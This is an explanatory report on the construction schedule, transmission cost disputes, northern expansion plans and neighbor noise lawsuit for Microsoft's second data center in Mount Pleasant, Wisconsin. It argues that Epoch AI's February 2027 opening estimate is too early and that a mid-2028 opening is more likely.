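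FERC and the PSC do not appear to have ruled on the Mount Pleasant agreement by early December 2026. The agreement was still pending at FERC on October 2, when ATC's *Industry News* (2026) projected that the company's network rate would fall by about 6% in 2027 if FERC approved its filings. FERC will also set the agreement's effective date. A late date could leave other customers with some of the construction costs, since ATC was already billing utilities for work in progress in April.

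In its request to the PSC for new general rates, We Energies forecast that its data center customers would pay $195 million for transmission in 2027 and $369 million in 2028. Those forecasts assume an arrangement with ATC of this kind. In November the PSC approved a smaller increase than We Energies requested (Kiefer 2026, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*). Utilities raise rates for many reasons, so the increase alone is not evidence that households are paying for data centers.

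## How far has construction got, and when will it open?

Microsoft expects to finish building the second data center around the middle of 2028. It will probably be fully operational then or a few months later, and part of it could start running earlier. In satellite images from May 2026, the main shell looked almost complete. Epoch AI's estimate that the data center will open in February 2027 is probably more than a year too early.

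### The build so far

Work at the second site began in 2024. That July, Walsh Construction, the general contractor for the first data center, was driving test piles west of it, according to Microsoft. Builders use test piles to learn about the soil before they design the foundations. Another contractor, Kiewit, began preparing the site in September and added night shifts, limited to quiet work, in October. By December, Kiewit was inviting bids for two data centers, MKE16 and MKE17, according to *Microsoft In Racine County*, a chronology from the county's development agency, RCEDC.

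Microsoft told WPR in January 2025 that it had paused early construction of the second phase to review its scope and design, and that the review would take months. Sean Ryan, a spokesperson for the village, said the aim was to incorporate new data center designs and that he had no reason to expect a change in the project's overall scope. According to ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* (2025), the pause covered both the second site (Area 3A in the village's plans) and the northern site at Durand Avenue (Area 2). Work on the first data center continued.

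It is unclear when the pause ended. On its June 2026 display boards, Microsoft dates grading and fencing at the second site to spring and early summer 2025, but it gives the same dates for the northern site, so they may be approximate. By September 26, 2025, Epoch AI could see a foundation and a finished substation in satellite images. Yet Microsoft told neighbors that Walsh would start the main phase, including foundations, steel and underground utilities, on November 1. Some of the foundation may date from before the pause, or November 1 may be when Walsh stepped up work that had already resumed. Microsoft did not explain in its updates why Walsh had replaced Kiewit.

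Epoch AI saw steel framing under way on January 28, 2026, and by mid-May the building's main shell looked almost complete.

Microsoft's updates make the project sound less advanced. In March and in its June press release, the company listed foundations, steel and underground utilities as the current work, the same three tasks it had announced the previous October. It may have reused the wording, but the updates could also be accurate. Epoch AI treats the second data center's three buildings as one, so the main shell could have been nearly finished while crews were still laying foundations for another.

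In July, Microsoft said crews would spend about eight weeks hauling soil between parts of the campus "to support future development", which sounds more like work for the northern expansion than for the second data center. Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer account of progress at the second site by early December 2026.

### Why a finished shell is not an open data center

After the shell is up, crews still have to install and test the power equipment, cooling, networks and servers. The first data center took nine months to go from looking finished on the outside to full operation. Its cooling equipment and backup generators looked complete from above in September 2025, but Microsoft didn't bring computing equipment online until April 2026 and declared the facility fully operational on June 23. In May 2026 the second data center's cooling equipment and generators were not yet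 complete, since Epoch AI described only its shell.

Sources also count different events as the opening. Epoch AI treats the first data center as operational from April 16, based on a Microsoft post on X, while Microsoft announced in June that construction was complete and the data center was fully operational. Microsoft's dates for the second data center are for the end of construction, and it warns on the boards that these dates do not indicate when a data center will operate.

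### Which opening date is most likely?

The dates given in September 2025 could all fit a 2028 opening. Brad Smith said the second data center would open "in about 2027, or after", according to WPR, which leaves room for 2028. The State of Wisconsin gave the end of 2028 for the $4 billion project. *Microsoft to invest an additional $4 billion in Mount Pleasant*, by the Kenosha business group KABA, summarizes a BizTimes report that operations would begin before the end of 2028.

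In March 2026 Microsoft became more specific, saying it expected to complete the second data center in early 2028. On the June boards it gave mid-2028 for all three buildings, and in a press release the same day it gave only the year, 2028. The schedule may have slipped by a few months between March and June, or the March date may have been approximate. Lehr (2026), in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, wrote "by 2028", which could suggest an earlier date, but the wording in the press release is "in 2028".

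Epoch AI's estimate of February 20, 2027 is the outlier. It gives three reasons, and none of them is strong.

The first basis for Epoch AI's estimate of a February 2027 opening is the delay between the start of land clearing at the two sites. Epoch AI does not explain the calculation, but its dates fit the assumption that the second data center would take as long as the first. By its count, the first took 33 months, from land clearing in July 2023 to operation in April 2026. Counting back 33 months from February 2027 gives May 2024, a month after the village's plan commission approved grading at the second site. This calculation would make no allowance for the pause of roughly ten months between January and November 2025. Including the pause would move the opening to about December 2027, or later if the redesign made some of the early work useless.

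The second reason relies on a schedule for the first data center, which doesn't show when the second will open. Epoch AI notes that in March 2025 Microsoft called its first phase "fully on track", and that the company had expected to complete its "southern datacenter buildings" and begin preparing them for operation by late 2026. That schedule dates from July 2023, when the southern buildings were those that became the first data center. Microsoft (2023) had shown the same timeline at a public meeting that June, before it owned the land for the second.

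Epoch AI's third reason is the Microsoft load that the grid operator MISO was planning for in 2026, though Epoch AI admits this load doesn't fully fit its estimates. Grid operators also have to plan for demand before it arrives, so the figure is weak evidence of an opening date.

A better comparison starts from the foundations, because most of the second data center's construction came after the pause:

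| Stage | First data center | Second data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main foundation work starts | November 2023 | November 2025 |
| Steel going up | February 2024 | January 2026 |
| Equipment comes online | April 2026 | April 2028, at the same pace |
| Fully operational | June 2026 | June 2028, at the same pace |

The second data center is almost exactly two years behind the first, which suggests it will open in mid-2028, the date Microsoft gives. The comparison is rough, because Walsh's experience of building nearly the same thing next door could save time, while any redesign for newer chips could cause delays.

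Microsoft's record on the first data center suggests its dates can be wrong by about half a year in either direction. In 2023 it planned to start preparing the buildings for operation in late 2026, but they were fully operational by June of that year. In January 2025, however, a spokesperson told ENR that the first phase was on track to operate that year, which was several months too optimistic. With an error of that size, the second data center would be completed between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The earliest of those dates is still about ten months after Epoch AI's completion date.

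A partial opening in 2027 is still possible, which would make Smith's "about 2027" partly right. Microsoft's June boards show that it plans to prepare the "initial" buildings for operation from 2027 through 2028, so one building could start work while crews finish the others. But the opening could be delayed if the second data center is ready before its high-voltage lines are. That is more likely if the dispute over who pays for the lines slows the work, though there is no sign yet that it has.

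### The northern expansion is a separate project

Much of the recent news about Microsoft in Mount Pleasant is about other buildings. On January 26, 2026, the village board unanimously approved site plans for up to 15 more data centers, nine along Durand Avenue and six along International Drive, according to TMJ4's *Racine County residents consider potential impact of proposed Microsoft expansion*. WPR put their value at more than $13 billion. Microsoft declined to comment on the cost and said the plans were at an early stage.

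The plan for Durand Avenue has changed repeatedly. In August 2024, BizTimes described six buildings with 2 million square feet of data center space. By January 2026 the plan had nine buildings with just over 5.2 million square feet, and in October Microsoft proposed seven with more than 5.8 million, Casey reported. The average building in the October plan is over 40% larger than in the January one, although both totals probably include some offices and guardhouses.

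Microsoft said the latest change would let it build faster and did not reflect "a reduction in our ambition". The floor area supports the second claim. The village lowered its estimate of the site's taxable value from around $10 million an acre to $7.7 million, but Ryan attributed this to more cautious assumptions about what the buildings would be worth.

The plan commission unanimously approved the seven-building plan on October 14, with more than a dozen conditions. The village board was due to vote later that month, but it is unclear whether the board has approved the change. Samuel Schultz, the village's community development director, said the floor area would probably change again.

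Epoch AI's July 2026 projection of 2,263 MW for the whole campus in 2028 is based on the nine-building plan, so it is already out of date. It is also likely to be far too high for that year, even if Microsoft eventually builds that much. Epoch AI assumes that all nine buildings will be operating by May 2028, two years after it saw grading for them. In June, however, Microsoft expected to complete only the first four by late 2028, with the rest following through 2030. Microsoft has not confirmed any construction dates for the land it calls Area 4/North, which appears to be the International Drive site.

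Microsoft also plans a data center project on around 240 acres in Kenosha, about 8 miles from the Mount Pleasant campus. That project is not part of the $4 billion commitment either.

### Noise and relations with neighbors

On July 1, 2026, three residents of neighboring Sturtevant sued Microsoft in federal court over noise from the first data center. They accuse the company of private nuisance and negligence in *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Ostergaard, Wade and Wade, 2026). They want to represent everyone who lives within 1.5 miles, which they put at more than a thousand households. One plaintiff, Garret Ostergaard, said the constant noise had disturbed his sleep so much that he changed his work shift.

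In April, Microsoft traced a humming sound to cooling fans running at high speed during startup, and said it had not expected the hum to travel so far (*Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter*, 2026). It promised to limit fan speeds and install parts to reduce the sound. On June 18, it said its measures had "fully resolved the issue", citing its own monitoring and several neighbors.

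This was probably premature. The residents sued less than two weeks later, and on July 20 Microsoft said it was still working on short-term measures. It also said it was committed to the "evaluation" of additional sound-reducing parts, whereas in June it had said it would install them.

Microsoft says the noise complies with the local ordinance. The plaintiffs reply that the decibel scale usually used for such rules misses much of the low-frequency sound that large cooling systems produce. But the neighbors they quote mostly describe a hum they can hear, so their case may not depend on that argument. Noise can also be a nuisance even if it complies with an ordinance.

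The lawsuit concerns the operation of the first data center and doesn't directly threaten construction of the second, but it could affect the design. If the second data center uses similar fans, Microsoft will have to keep twice as many quiet, and quieter equipment would be easier to install during construction than afterward. Village officials are also paying more attention to noise. In October the plan commission added a condition that Microsoft look into noise protection for part of the northern site.

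A resident told state regulators in April 2026 that she had endured two years of "constant and rhythmic banging" while Microsoft built the first data center. Others have complained about dust, light, traffic and the loss of a rural landscape, according to Casey. Microsoft runs street sweepers for about ten hours a day and washes truck tires at the exits. The village lets crews work from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day. Shorter hours would probably slow the second data center, but the village does not appear to have proposed them.

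In September 2026, Microsoft gave up a development incentive worth up to $5 million a year so the money could go toward property tax relief, according to FOX6 News' *Mount Pleasant data center* (2026). Its agreement with the village had allowed it to recover 42% of the property taxes on its new buildings, up to that limit. Hanson's *Mount Pleasant data center* (2026) puts the amount returning to the village at just under $5 million. It is unclear whether Microsoft has waived the incentive for good or will decide each year. Either way, $5 million is 0.125% of the $4 billion commitment, far too little to affect whether or how fast Microsoft builds.
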